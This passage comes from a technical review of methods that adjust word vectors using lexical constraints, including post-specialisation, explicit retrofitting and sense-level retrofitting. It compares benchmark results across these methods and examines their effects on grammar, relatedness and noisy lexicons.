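The gains are smaller than those from BabelNet, which raised the English score to 0.65, but the rules need no dictionary. The gains are also mostly indirect, because SimLex-999 lists words in their dictionary form and so contains no pairs like "look" and "looking". Pulling a word toward its other forms may help by averaging out some of the noise in its vector. Antonym rules helped English and Italian more than German, where they added less than 0.01.

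The researchers also ran retrofitting and counter-fitting on the same rule-based pairs for English, German and Italian, and Attract-Repel scored highest for all six sets of vectors. The comparison with counter-fitting is more informative because counter-fitting used both lists, while retrofitting could use only the synonyms.

The rules also produce wrong pairs, treating "tent" and "intent" as antonyms, and likewise "press" and "impress". Some correct pairs cause trouble too. Before morph-fitting, the nearest neighbours of "book" were "books", "memoir", "novel", "storybooks" and "blurb". Afterwards they were "booked", "rebook", "booking", "rebooked" and "books". The rules link the noun to forms of the verb, as in booking a table, and since each spelling has one vector, verb forms displaced most of the noun's neighbours. The neighbours of "slow" improved. "Fast" had been the nearest, and it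 dropped out of the top five although no rule connects the two words.

The adjusted vectors also improved dialogue state tracking in German and Italian, though hardly in English, which has fewer word forms to bring together.

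## Extending the change to words the lexicon does not list

Attract-Repel moves only the words in its constraints, and a lexicon lists far fewer words than a set of word vectors contains. In *Post-Specialisation*, Vulić, Glavaš and colleagues (2018) reused the constraints of earlier studies: 640,435 synonym pairs from PPDB and 11,939 antonym pairs from BabelNet. These pairs covered 16.6% of the vocabulary of one set of skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia and 15.3% of the 200,000 most frequent words in fastText, a variant of skip-gram that builds a word's vector from vectors for the letter sequences in it.

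Longer lists barely improve coverage. The lists from WordNet and Roget's thesaurus have 1.4 million pairs, more than twice as many, but Glavaš and Vulić (2018), in *Explicit Retrofitting of Distributional Word Vectors*, counted only 57,320 different words in them, so the average word occurs in about 49 pairs. The lists still cover only 14.6% of the frequent fastText words. Some of the uncovered words, such as names and misspellings, have no synonyms or antonyms to list, but others, such as slang, technical terms and inflected forms, do.

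Unlisted words keep their old positions while the listed ones move, which can make the vectors worse. Suppose "expensive" and "costly" are listed and move together. "Overpriced" is not listed, so it stays behind, perhaps next to "cheap". In *RetroGAN*, Colon-Hernandez, Xin and colleagues (2021) ran Attract-Repel with its lexicon limited to constraints covering a chosen share of the benchmark words. With 5% of the words, the SimLex-999 score was 0.347, well below the 0.464 of the unadjusted fastText vectors. It rose to 0.550 with 10% and 0.759 with 50%.

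### Learning from the words that moved

Post-specialisation, the method of Vulić and colleagues, uses the words that Attract-Repel has moved as examples of how to move the others. It has three steps:

1. Run Attract-Repel on the constraints. Every seen word, meaning a word that occurs in a constraint, now has an old vector $x_i$ and a new vector $x'_i$.
2. Train a function $f$ to predict the new vector from the old one. Nine tenths of the seen words serve as training examples, and the rest show when to stop training.
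3. Apply $f$ to the old vector of every unseen word.

The seen words keep their Attract-Repel vectors. Vulić and colleagues tried replacing these with the predictions of $f$ and got worse results, since the predictions are only approximations.

This can separate a word from its opposite even when no constraint covers that word. In an invented example, the first number of each vector reflects contexts that all price words share, and the second reflects a slight difference between the contexts of low-price and high-price words.

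| Word | Old vector | New vector |
|---|---|---|
| cheap (seen) | (0.9, −0.2) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| expensive (seen) | (0.9, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| overpriced (unseen) | (0.8, 0.24) | (0.44, 0.60), predicted |

Attract-Repel lowered the cosine between "cheap" and "expensive" from 0.91 to 0. Multiplying the first coordinate of each word's original vector by 5/9 and the second by 2.5 reproduces the change to both vectors. Applying the same multiplication to "overpriced", which the lexicon does not list, gives its predicted vector. Its cosine with "cheap" falls from 0.87 to −0.15, while its cosine with "expensive" stays at about 0.99.

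### Which function, and which loss

The function in this example is linear: each new number is a weighted sum of the old ones. For vectors of 300 numbers, a linear map has 90,000 weights. Vulić and colleagues doubted that so simple a map could imitate hundreds of thousands of separate pulls and pushes, so they also tried a neural network with five hidden layers of 512 units, which has about 1.4 million weights. They combined each kind of function with two losses. The first is the squared error,

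$$\sum_i\lVert f(x_i)-x'_i\rVert^2$$

and the second is a ranking loss,

$$\sum_i\sum_{j}\tau\big(0.6-\cos(f(x_i),x'_i)+\cos(f(x_i),x'_j)\big)$$

where $j$ runs over 25 other seen words and $\tau$ again turns negative numbers into zero. If the prediction for "expensive" has a cosine of 0.7 with the true new vector of "expensive" and 0.3 with that of "violin", the cost is 0.6 − 0.7 + 0.3 = 0.2. If the cosine with "violin" is 0.05, the cost is zero. The ranking loss therefore ignores errors that leave a prediction much closer to its own target than to any other, whereas the squared error penalises every deviation, including errors in length that a cosine would never register.

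To test the functions on unseen words, Vulić and colleagues used a hold-out setting, in which they removed every constraint containing a word from SimLex-999 or SimVerb-3500. Attract-Repel alone then changes none of the test words. They also tested with all the constraints in place. These are the scores for GloVe:

| | SimLex-999, held out | SimVerb-3500, held out | SimLex-999, all constraints | SimVerb-3500, all constraints |
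|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 0.408 | 0.286 | 0.408 | 0.286 |
| Attract-Repel alone | 0.408 | 0.286 | 0.690 | 0.578 |
| Linear, squared error | 0.504 | 0.384 | 0.690 | 0.578 |
| Network, squared error | 0.549 | 0.407 | 0.694 | 0.586 |
| Linear, ranking | 0.548 | 0.422 | 0.697 | 0.582 |
| Network, ranking | 0.603 | 0.480 | 0.705 | 0.600 |

The network and the ranking loss each improved the results, and combining them worked best. In the hold-out setting, the best version raised the SimLex-999 score of the skip-gram vectors from 0.414 to 0.531 and that of the fastText vectors from 0.383 to 0.471. Adding layers to the network helped only up to a certain depth.

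### Why the gain shrinks when the test words are listed

On GloVe, the best function adds 0.195 to the SimLex-999 score when the test words are held out of the constraints, but only 0.015 when they are not. The constraints contain 93.7% of the SimLex-999 words, and those words keep their Attract-Repel vectors, so the function can change a pair's cosine only if at least one of the two words is unlisted. If the unlisted words were spread evenly, about one SimLex-999 pair in eight would include one. The constraints contain fewer of the SimVerb-3500 words, 87.2%, and the gain there is slightly larger, at 0.022.

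Results in two other languages fit this explanation. The German constraints cover 64.8% of the words in the German SimLex-999, and the function raised the score from 0.422 to 0.466. The Italian constraints cover 99.3%, and the score stayed at 0.616. When Vulić and colleagues held out the test words, scores in both languages were higher than with the unadjusted vectors, rising from 0.267 to 0.367 in German and from 0.363 to 0.428 in Italian.

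The hold-out scores also remain well below those Attract-Repel reaches with constraints on the test words. On SimLex-999, the function recovers 69% of Attract-Repel's gain for GloVe, 48% for skip-gram and 36% for fastText. Part of the shortfall arises because removing constraints for the test also leaves fewer training examples. On the other hand, benchmark words are common and have reliable vectors, while the words a real lexicon omits tend to be rarer.

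Post-specialisation also works after retrofitting or counter-fitting. Vulić and colleagues found that the gains were smaller than with Attract-Repel, and smallest with retrofitting, which cannot use antonyms.

### Explicit retrofitting: learning from the constraints directly

Glavaš and Vulić leave out Attract-Repel and train the function directly on the constraints. Each constraint is a pair of words, with no new vectors to learn from, so they first convert it into target distances. Synonyms get a target cosine distance of 0 and antonyms a target of 2, the largest possible. They also find the four words nearest to each word of the pair in the original space and use the existing distances as targets.

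Each constraint yields nine training pairs. In Glavaš and Vulić's illustration, the synonyms "bright" and "light" have a target distance of 0, while "bright" and "sunset" keep their distance of 0.35 and "light" and "bulb" keep theirs of 0.27. The network has to bring the synonyms together without also bringing merely related words closer.

They compared two losses. One is the squared difference between each pair's new distance and its target. The other, the contrastive loss, looks only at the gap between a constraint pair and a neighbour. For a synonym pair with new distance $g'_1$ and a neighbour with old distance $g_i$ and new distance $g'_i$, it is

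$$\big(g_i-(g'_i-g'_1)\big)^2$$

If "bright" and "light" end up 0.1 apart and "bright" and "sunset" 0.45 apart, the gap is the intended 0.35, so the contrastive loss is zero. The first loss would still penalise both distances. Another term, with a weight of 0.3, keeps each new vector close in direction to its old one. Smaller weights distorted the original space too much, and larger ones suppressed the effect of the constraints.

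The next table gives SimLex-999 scores with the contrastive loss when the constraints cover none of the test words and when they cover 99% of them. In their talk slides, Glavaš and Vulić (2018) call the first a pessimistic estimate of real performance and the second an optimistic one.

| | GloVe | fastText | Skip-gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 0.407 | 0.383 | 0.414 |
| Explicit retrofitting, 0% covered | 0.582 | 0.433 | 0.435 |
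| Explicit retrofitting, 99% covered | 0.623 | 0.419 | 0.449 |

Including the test words in the lexicon makes little difference to the score, and for fastText the score falls. Glavaš and Vulić take this to mean that the network learns a general function and does not overfit to the listed words. It is also a weakness, because the network fails to use constraints that contain the test pairs themselves. Unlike post-specialisation, explicit retrofitting passes every word through the function, including the listed ones, so it does not store what the lexicon records about individual pairs.

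The published comparison probably understates this weakness. Glavaš and Vulić report a score of 0.690 for Attract-Repel on GloVe with the test words covered. Their six Attract-Repel scores, across three sets of vectors and two benchmarks, match those in the post-specialisation paper to the third decimal, and that paper used the smaller lists from PPDB and BabelNet. *Adversarial Propagation and Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer of Word Vector Specialization* (Ponti, Vulić and colleagues, 2018) reports that Attract-Repel reaches 0.781 with the WordNet and Roget lists on which Glavaš and Vulić trained their network.

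With the test words held out, synonym constraints alone raised the GloVe score from 0.407 to 0.465, and antonym constraints alone raised it to 0.451. Using both raised it to 0.582, a much larger gain than the two separate gains added together. A possible reason is that training on synonyms alone includes no examples of nearby words that should end up far apart, and training on antonyms alone includes no examples of words that should move closer.

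*Semantic Specialization for Knowledge-based Word Sense Disambiguation* uses a similar design for vectors from BERT, a language model that computes a separate vector for each occurrence of a word. The researchers left BERT unchanged and trained two functions on top of it, one for words in context and one for dictionary senses. The training combines the Attract-Repel objective with self-training, and the functions' design limits how far a vector can move.

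### Adding a discriminator

When a function cannot tell which of several places a word should go to, a compromise between them may give the lowest loss. The predicted vector then lies in a region where no real adjusted word lies. Ponti and colleagues tried to prevent this with a second network, the discriminator. It receives a vector and estimates whether Attract-Repel produced it or the function $G$ predicted it, and its loss is

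$$L_D=-\sum_i\log P(\text{predicted}\mid G(x_i))-\sum_i\log P(\text{genuine}\mid x'_i)$$

$G$ is trained with the two labels swapped, so its loss falls when the discriminator classifies predictions as genuine vectors. Training cycles through five steps for the discriminator, one for $G$ against the discriminator, and one for $G$ on the ranking loss. Without the ranking loss, $G$ could produce realistic vectors that belong to the wrong words.

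*Enhancing Word Embeddings with Knowledge Extracted from Lexical Resources* (Biesialska, Rafieian and Costa-jussà, 2020) changed the discriminator's loss. A discriminator that outputs a probability gives $G$ little guidance once it can easily tell genuine vectors from predicted ones. The new discriminator outputs an unbounded score, and its loss compares the average scores of the two kinds of vector to estimate the Wasserstein distance between them.

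Researchers have run all the methods described so far on the same vectors, with the WordNet and Roget lists and held-out test words, so the results can be compared directly.

| | GloVe, SimLex-999 | GloVe, SimVerb-3500 | Skip-gram, SimLex-999 | Skip-gram, SimVerb-3500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 0.407 | 0.280 | 0.414 | 0.272 |
| Explicit retrofitting | 0.582 | 0.439 | 0.435 | 0.329 |
| Post-specialisation | 0.645 | 0.531 | 0.553 | 0.430 |
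| With a discriminator | 0.652 | 0.552 | 0.581 | 0.434 |
| With the Wasserstein loss | 0.661 | 0.553 | 0.580 | 0.446 |

Post-specialisation clearly beats explicit retrofitting. Adding the discriminator to plain post-specialisation raises scores by 0.004 to 0.028, though some of that gain may come from the wider network, since Ponti and colleagues used layers of 2,048 units. When the constraints cover the test words, the discriminator changes scores by 0.004 or less. The Wasserstein loss adds about 0.01 at most. The choice of word lists had a larger effect than the discriminator or the loss. Post-specialisation scored 0.603 on SimLex-999 with PPDB and BabelNet and 0.645 with WordNet and Roget.

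Biesialska and colleagues also compiled 3.5 million English synonym pairs from BabelNet, but only 1,024 antonym pairs. Using only these pairs, Attract-Repel left GloVe's SimLex-999 score at 0.407, even when the lists included the test words. Yet a post-specialisation network trained on the resulting vectors scored 0.699. This is hard to explain, because a network trained on vectors that had hardly changed should learn to leave words where they are. The researchers call their English results with the extra constraints inconclusive. The BabelNet pairs and the Wasserstein loss raised the hold-out scores only from 0.358 to 0.367 in German and from 0.356 to 0.367 in Italian.

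*RetroGAN* adds a second function that maps adjusted vectors back to the original space, and a loss that requires a word to return to its starting point. This discourages the first function from mapping two words to the same point. On SimLex-999 with the test words held out, Colon-Hernandez and colleagues found no gain. *RetroGAN* scored 0.603, and their own run of the model with a single discriminator scored 0.613. On a benchmark of rare words, which is closer to the cases these methods are meant for, *RetroGAN* did much better. It scored 0.524, against 0.390 for the single-discriminator model, 0.377 for Attract-Repel and 0.297 for the unadjusted fastText vectors. Before adjustment, the neighbours of "doggo", an internet word for a dog, included "bae", "rad" and "furbabies". Afterwards they included "dachshund", "corgi" and "whippet", but also "amigos".

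Colon-Hernandez and colleagues also found that applying a learned function to listed words lowers scores. When the constraints covered half of the benchmark words, Attract-Repel alone scored 0.759 on SimLex-999, *RetroGAN* 0.755 and the single-discriminator model 0.685. They attribute the loss to imprecise predictions. Keeping the Attract-Repel vectors for listed words, as Vulić and colleagues recommend, avoids this loss.

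### Languages without a lexicon

A function that works on unseen English words may also work on words of another language, if those words lie in the same space. Rotating Italian vectors, for example, can bring them into the English space, so that "costoso" lies near "expensive". The rotation does not change the cosines between Italian words, so any later change in an Italian score comes from the function.

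Glavaš and Vulić computed the alignment from the 4,000 most frequent English words and their machine translations, then applied the network they had trained on English constraints. The SimLex-999 scores rose from 0.407 to 0.533 in German, from 0.360 to 0.448 in Italian and from 0.249 to 0.315 in Croatian. Ponti and colleagues needed no translations. They used an existing method that finds a first rotation by training a discriminator to tell the two languages apart, takes the closest words across languages as a dictionary, and uses it to refine the rotation. Their scores rose from 0.417 to 0.525 in German and from 0.297 to 0.431 in Italian. German and Italian have large lexicons, but the researchers treated them as if they did not so that they could use existing test data.

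This transfer is less reliable for languages more distant from English. *Cross-lingual Semantic Specialization via Lexical Relation Induction* (Ponti, Vulić and colleagues, 2019) proposes transferring the constraints instead of the function. The program translates both words of each English pair by replacing each with the nearest word of the other language in the shared space. Many of the resulting pairs are wrong, because the alignment is imperfect and a word with several senses may be translated in the wrong sense. Two classifiers trained on the English constraints, one for synonyms and one for antonyms, then discard the pairs that look invalid. The program uses the remaining pairs to run Attract-Repel and post-specialisation entirely within the new language.

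| Language | Unadjusted | Transferred function | Transferred constraints, Attract-Repel only | Transferred constraints, with post-specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.426 | 0.503 | 0.500 | 0.565 |
| Italian | 0.304 | 0.392 | 0.525 | 0.512 |
| Hebrew | 0.368 | 0.380 | 0.454 | 0.522 |
| Finnish | 0.240 | 0.314 | 0.394 | 0.490 |
| Croatian | 0.344 | 0.376 | 0.425 | 0.505 |
| Turkish | 0.535 | 0.464 | 0.554 | 0.613 |
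| Polish | 0.395 | 0.344 | 0.433 | 0.534 |
| Russian | 0.270 | 0.402 | 0.331 | 0.507 |

Averaged over the eight languages, transferring the function adds 0.04 to the score, and transferring the constraints with post-specialisation adds 0.17. In Turkish and Polish, the transferred function lowered the score. Ponti and colleagues suspect that their newer method depends less on the quality of the shared space. This is plausible, because a badly placed word can still have the right nearest neighbour and a classifier can remove a wrong translation, whereas the function uses every word's position as it is. The antonym classifier was not very accurate, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false pairs) of 66.9 out of 100, against 81.4 for synonyms, but dropping the antonyms altogether gave worse results.

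Researchers have since applied cross-lingual specialisation to Chinese vectors, in *SexWEs* (2022), to detect sexism on social media.

### How much of the adjustment is regular

In the hold-out setting, no constraint mentions a test word, so the improvement must come from a regularity in how other words moved. The learned function takes only a word's original vector as input, so anything it uses to separate "overpriced" from "cheap" must already be in those vectors. The text they were trained on therefore carries some information about the distinctions the lexicon makes.

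The regularity could be local, with an unseen word moving the way its seen neighbours moved. If "expensive" is held out while "costly" and "pricey" stay in the training data, for example, a network could do well by interpolating between them. The regularity could also be global, with the adjustment strengthening some directions of the space and weakening others for all words alike. A linear map can capture only the global kind, since it applies the same weights to every word. With the ranking loss, the linear map achieves 72% of the network's hold-out gain on SimLex-999 for GloVe, but only 46% for skip-gram and 41% for fastText. Much of the adjustment is therefore a reweighting of directions, at least for GloVe.

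The regularity may not involve opposites. A function that weakens directions of shared topic would lower the cosines of related pairs such as "car" and "petrol", and so raise the SimLex-999 score without separating any antonym pairs. The hold-out correlations do not show how much of the gain comes from this effect and how much from separating antonyms. Explicit retrofitting with antonym constraints alone improves the score by 0.044, but this gain could also come from changes to related pairs, since the training pairs include the near neighbours of every listed word.

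Vector length can also be partly predicted from the original vector. Kamath and colleagues trained a network to imitate LEAR, which gives general words longer vectors. Their loss combines the cosine distance between the predicted and true vectors with a penalty for the wrong length. They report the largest gains where many test words were missing from the lexicon, so the original vector must contain some information about how general a word is. Linear maps did worse here too.

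A function of this kind cannot supply the part of the adjustment that is specific to individual words. Suppose a word in the earlier example has the old vector (0.8, 0), which does not indicate whether it means a low or a high price. The map sends it to (0.44, 0), equally close to "cheap" and "expensive". Moving it to the correct side requires a constraint on that word.

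## What happens to the rest of the space

Vectors learned from text reflect grammar, topic and association as well as similarity of meaning. Retrofitting and its successors move words based only on similarity, but moving a word toward its synonyms also changes its distance to the rest of the vocabulary. The side effects depend on the method and the lexicon.

### Grammar

The table gives the percentage of syntactic analogies, such as "car is to cars as bird is to …", that Faruqui and colleagues answered correctly with the original vectors, and how much that percentage changed after retrofitting.

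| Vectors | Unadjusted | PPDB | WordNet, synonyms | WordNet, all links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 67.0 | −0.4 | −12.4 | −8.4 |
| Skip-gram | 73.9 | −2.3 | −13.6 | −10.7 |
| Multilingual | 45.5 | +4.3 | −12.3 | −10.6 |
| Global Context | 10.9 | +5.3 | −1.7 | −0.6 |

Retrofitting GloVe with WordNet synonyms lowers its accuracy by 12.4 points, or about 1,300 of the 10,675 questions. Faruqui and colleagues attribute such losses to the task, which tests grammar, while retrofitting adds information about meaning. But PPDB also adds information about meaning, and it does almost no harm.

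A likelier cause is which word forms each lexicon lists. WordNet mostly lists dictionary forms, so "car" and "bird" have synonyms there and move, while "cars" and "birds" stay where they were. If $m$ is the movement of a word, the analogy now gives

$$q_{\text{cars}}-q_{\text{car}}+q_{\text{bird}}=\big(\hat q_{\text{cars}}-\hat q_{\text{car}}+\hat q_{\text{bird}}\big)+\big(m_{\text{bird}}-m_{\text{car}}\big)$$

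and the last bracket is pure error. Suppose all vectors have length 1 and "car" and "bird" each have a single synonym at a cosine of 0.5. Each word then moves by 0.33, and if the two movements are at right angles the error is 0.47. The step from "car" to "cars" is itself only 0.77 long if their cosine is 0.7. PPDB comes from running text, so it can link "cars" to "automobiles" as well as "car" to "automobile". When both forms of a word move in the same way, the movements cancel.

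Retrofitting with PPDB even improved the analogy scores of weaker vectors, from 31.5 to 46.2 for the log-bilinear vectors, from 40.8 to 52.5 for a CBOW model trained on the same news text, and from 40.3 to 49.9 for skip-gram vectors from a small Wikipedia corpus. Averaging a poorly estimated vector with its synonyms' vectors probably removes some noise, which matters less for vectors trained on billions of words.

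Faruqui and colleagues also plotted eight adjective-adverb pairs, using skip-gram vectors with 100 numbers per word. The lines from adjective to adverb pointed in different directions before retrofitting and in the same direction afterwards. This seems to contradict the table, but the plot covers only eight pairs from one of the nine question types. Its vectors also have fewer numbers per word than Google's and may be among the weaker sets that gained. The plot shows only the two directions in which the points vary most, so the lines could still diverge in the other 98.

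Alignment can also improve while wrong answers increase, because an answer counts only if the right word is the nearest one in the whole vocabulary. If a lexicon links "quickly", "rapidly" and "swiftly" to each other, retrofitting shrinks the differences between them to two fifths of their original size. The lines from "quick" to "quickly" and from "rapid" to "rapidly" may then be almost parallel, but a small error is enough to make "rapidly" the nearest word when the answer is "quickly".

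### Relatedness

Tuning vectors for similarity with synonyms alone mostly does not make them worse on relatedness. In *Specializing Word Embeddings for Similarity or Relatedness*, Kiela, Hill and Clark (2015) trained skip-gram vectors on 8 billion words and adjusted them with a thesaurus that has synonyms for almost 80,000 words. They also tried word pairs from a free-association experiment.

| Method | SimLex-999 (similarity) | MEN (relatedness) |
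|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram, unadjusted | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| Retrofitting, synonyms | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Further skip-gram training on synonyms | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Joint training, one random synonym at a time | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Joint training, all synonyms every time | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Retrofitting, associations | 0.32 | 0.71 |

Only one of the synonym-based methods lowered the MEN score. It adds all of a word's synonyms as extra context words each time the word occurs in the text, so if a word has many synonyms, they can outnumber the real context words. Retrofitting keeps at least half the weight on the original vector, and a word's synonyms usually share its topic, so "car" stays near "petrol" when it moves toward "automobile".

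*Extrofitting* (Jo and Choi, 2018) reports similar results from retrofitting GloVe vectors of four lengths, from 50 to 300 dimensions, with the full WordNet graph. The SimLex-999 score rose by 0.10 to 0.11 at every length, and the MEN score rose by 0.01 to 0.02. The WordSim-353 score fell by less than 0.01 at three lengths and rose by 0.01 at the fourth.

Methods that also use antonyms do have a drawback. In *Learning Lexical Subspaces in a Distributional Vector Space*, Arora, Chakraborty and Cheung (2020) adjusted the same GloVe vectors with several methods, first using a set of pairs from WordNet and then the longer lists that Vulić and Mrkšić had compiled for LEAR. Here, WordSim-353 refers only to the dataset's related pairs.

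| Vectors | SimLex-999 | MEN | WordSim-353 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unadjusted** | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| **WordNet pairs:** retrofitting | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| Counter-fitting | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| LEAR | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| LexSub | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| **LEAR's lists:** retrofitting | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Counter-fitting | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| LEAR | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| LexSub | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.48 |

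Counter-fitting roughly halved the WordSim-353 score. With the longer lists, LEAR reached the highest SimLex-999 score but lost the most information about relatedness. LEAR uses Attract-Repel's terms, which push a word away from other words in the same training batch whether or not they are related, so "coffee" and "cup" can move apart if they appear in the same batch. LEAR's pull toward the original vectors is too weak to prevent this.

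The antonyms may not be the only cause of counter-fitting's losses. Arora and colleagues also gave the method pairs of general and specific words and pairs of wholes and parts, which Mrkšić and colleagues had not used. Counter-fitting pulls a whole and its part toward the same direction, as it does with synonyms. Retrofitting lost nothing when given the same pairs, but it stops well short of merging linked words. Running counter-fitting without these pairs would show how much of the loss comes from the antonyms.

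Whether separating opposites loses relatedness depends on how relatedness is defined. In *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) define related words as those that play complementary roles in one scene, such as "coffee" and "mug". By that definition "hot" and "cold" are only weakly to moderately related, although they occur in similar contexts and would count as related on the older benchmarks. Xiao and colleagues also found that in topic models, which group the words of a document collection into themes, more similarity helped with tasks that need similarity and hurt those that need relatedness, while more relatedness had the opposite effect.

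LexSub, the method that Arora and colleagues propose, avoids most of the trade-off by applying the constraints to a projection of the vectors. For a pair of synonyms or antonyms, it measures the distance

$$d(Wx,\,Wy)$$

where $d$ is the cosine distance and $W$ is a learned table that turns each vector into a shorter one. The training moves synonyms together and antonyms apart in this smaller space, while a separate penalty keeps the full vectors near their original positions. Two words can therefore stay close in the full space, because they share a topic, and still be far apart in the projection.

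LexSub's full vectors kept their relatedness scores, and their SimLex-999 score rose from 0.37 to 0.50 with the WordNet pairs. Arora and colleagues tested how well the projection captured synonymy by scoring how many of each test word's WordNet synonyms appeared among its 100 nearest neighbours and how high they ranked. The score was 0.15 for the original vectors, 0.21 for the full vectors and 0.46 in the projection, slightly above LEAR's 0.43. The drawback is that a program has to use the right one of the two spaces for each purpose.

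### Words with several senses

In the earlier example with "mean", retrofitting made "nasty" part of the new vector for "average", because each spelling has only one vector. Jauhar, Dyer and Hovy (2015), in *Ontologically Grounded Multi-sense Representation Learning for Semantic Vector Space Models*, avoid this by giving every WordNet sense its own vector and linking senses instead of spellings. The update for sense $j$ of word $i$ is

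$$v_{ij}=\frac{\alpha\,\hat u_i+\sum\beta_r\,v_{i'j'}}{\alpha+\sum\beta_r}$$

where $\hat u_i$ is the word's original vector, and the sums run over the senses linked to this one. The weight $\alpha$ is 1, and $\beta_r$ is 1 for synonyms and 0.5 for more general or more specific senses. All senses of a word start from the same vector and separate because they have different neighbours. The graph has 206,949 senses and 488,432 links, and the program runs in about 20 seconds.

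In the example, "mean" now has one sense linked to "average" and another linked to "nasty". The update settles at

$$v_{\text{average}}=\tfrac23\hat u_{\text{average}}+\tfrac13\hat u_{\text{mean}}$$

and "nasty" no longer enters through the lexicon. However, the original vector of "mean" mixes the contexts of both senses, so some of the contamination remains.

Ordinary retrofitting divides the neighbours' weight by the number of links, but this update does not. If a sense has ten synonyms, its word's original vector gets only 1/11 of the weight in each update. This would explain why Jauhar and colleagues found the clearest separation for senses with many neighbours.

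They tested the method on the same Global Context vectors that Faruqui and colleagues used, so the results can be roughly compared with those of ordinary retrofitting. Both studies used WordNet's synonyms and its more general and more specific terms. The first three columns are correlations multiplied by 100, and the TOEFL column is the percentage of correct answers.

| Global Context vectors | MEN | RG-65 | WordSim-353 | TOEFL |
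|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 31 | 63 | 62 | 61 |
| Retrofitted, one vector per word | 38 | 73 | 65 | 65 |
| Retrofitted, one vector per sense | 53 | 66 | 54 | 71 |

Separate senses did better on MEN and TOEFL and worse on RG-65 and WordSim-353. Jauhar and colleagues attribute the drop on WordSim-353 to the kinds of links, which favor similarity over relatedness. But ordinary retrofitting used the same kinds of links and gained slightly on that benchmark. The scoring rule may be part of the cause. For rated pairs, Jauhar and colleagues average the cosines over all combinations of the two words' senses, including combinations no rater had in mind. For TOEFL, they take the highest cosine, which picks out the relevant senses. They do not know why the MEN score improved so much here, when it fell from 0.65 to 0.56 for their own skip-gram vectors.

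Sense-level retrofitting can recover senses that are rare in the training text. The nearest neighbours of "climber" in the skip-gram vectors were "climbers", "skier" and "Loretan". After retrofitting, the plant sense was closest to "woodbine", "brier" and "kiwi", and the sporting sense to "lifter", "swinger" and "sharpshooter". The plant neighbours are clearly good, but the sporting ones are less so, since a skier seems closer to a climber than a sharpshooter does.

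A program also has to decide which sense of a word a sentence uses, and the retrofitted vectors don't help with this. On a benchmark of word pairs shown in sentences, they scored about 0.42, against 0.66 for vectors that Huang and colleagues had built by grouping each word's contexts. Jauhar and colleagues therefore also built a version of skip-gram that chooses a sense for each occurrence during training and applies the retrofitting update every 50 million words. It raised the RG-65 score to 0.73 but took about four hours and lowered the WordSim-353 score to 0.32. On the sentence benchmark, it scored 0.59, against 0.61 for the same program without WordNet.

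### Wrong and loose entries

The results of retrofitting depend on the quality of the links, and FrameNet has the loosest links of the lexicons that Faruqui and colleagues tried. These are the changes in points:

| Vectors | MEN | RG-65 | WordSim-353 | TOEFL | Analogies | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | −3.6 | −1.0 | −5.3 | +2.6 | −7.0 | 0.0 |
| Skip-gram | −3.2 | +2.6 | −4.9 | +1.3 | −7.3 | +0.5 |

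The published changes for the other two sets of vectors are identical on all six measures, which is almost certainly a copying error, so only the GloVe and skip-gram results are usable.

The structure of FrameNet's graph helps to explain the losses. It has 417,456 links among 10,822 words, an average of 77 neighbours per word, compared with 7 in PPDB and 4 among WordNet's synonyms. Half of each new vector is the mean of the neighbours' vectors, and the mean of 77 loosely related words carries little information about any one of them. Words in the same frame also share most of their neighbours, so they move toward nearly the same point.

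Jo and Choi's method is less sensitive. It adds a number to each vector, set to the same value for synonyms, and then computes a single projection that keeps groups of synonyms compact and apart from each other. FrameNet raised GloVe's MEN score from 0.75 to 0.78 with this method, nearly as much as PPDB did. A few bad groups matter less when the whole lexicon determines only one projection. But the projection applies to every word in the vocabulary, and it can also make the vectors worse. With fastText vectors, it lowered the RG-65 score by 0.03 to 0.05 for all four lexicons.

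The larger editions of PPDB cover more words but contain more false synonyms, and how much harm a false synonym does depends on the method. In retrofitting, a false synonym gets an eighth of the weight in each update if the word also has three true synonyms, and a twentieth if it has nine. In counter-fitting, each pair has its own term in the objective, so a false synonym pulls as hard as a true one, however many true ones the word has. A large, noisy lexicon therefore suits retrofitting better, at least for words with many true synonyms.

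*Embedding Retrofitting* (January 2026) tests noisy links in a system that answers questions about documents. The system uses all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns text into vectors of 384 numbers, to find the five passages closest to a question. Qwen3, a language model with four billion parameters, then writes an answer from them. The graph links words that occur within five words of each other, rather than words paired in a lexicon, so its links express relatedness at best.

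One collection has 512 documents from financial services, with an average of 34 hashtags each. The hashtags stand side by side, and four in a row create six links between words that may be unrelated. The raw documents produced 69,311 links. The other collection has 45 documents about American food-aid legislation and almost no hashtags. The researchers cleaned the documents by removing hashtag signs and very common words such as "the", and keeping only word pairs that occurred together at least twice.

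The table compares three versions of retrofitting. The first uses the ordinary update. The second smooths the update by moving each vector only a fifth of the way toward its new value in each sweep. The third learns to give some neighbours more weight than others. The table shows the relative change in an answer-quality score, which mostly measures similarity to an expected answer and overlap in names and numbers.

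| Documents | Ordinary | Smoothed | Weighted neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial, raw | −5.2% | −3.5% | −4.8% |
| Financial, cleaned | +5.1% | +4.8% | +3.2% |
| Legislation, cleaned | +7.5% | +6.2% | +4.1% |

All three losses on the raw documents were statistically significant at the 5% level. After cleaning, only the smoothed version's gains were significant. Removing the hashtag signs alone cut the graph to 4,812 links and turned the smoothed version's loss of 3.5% into a gain of 1.2%, which was not significant. The other two cleaning steps produced the rest of the gain.

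The smoothed version may be a weaker form of ordinary retrofitting. After ten sweeps the starting vector still has an extra weight of $0.8^{10}$, or about 0.11. This fits the results, since the smoothed version lost less than ordinary retrofitting on the raw graph and gained less on the cleaned ones.

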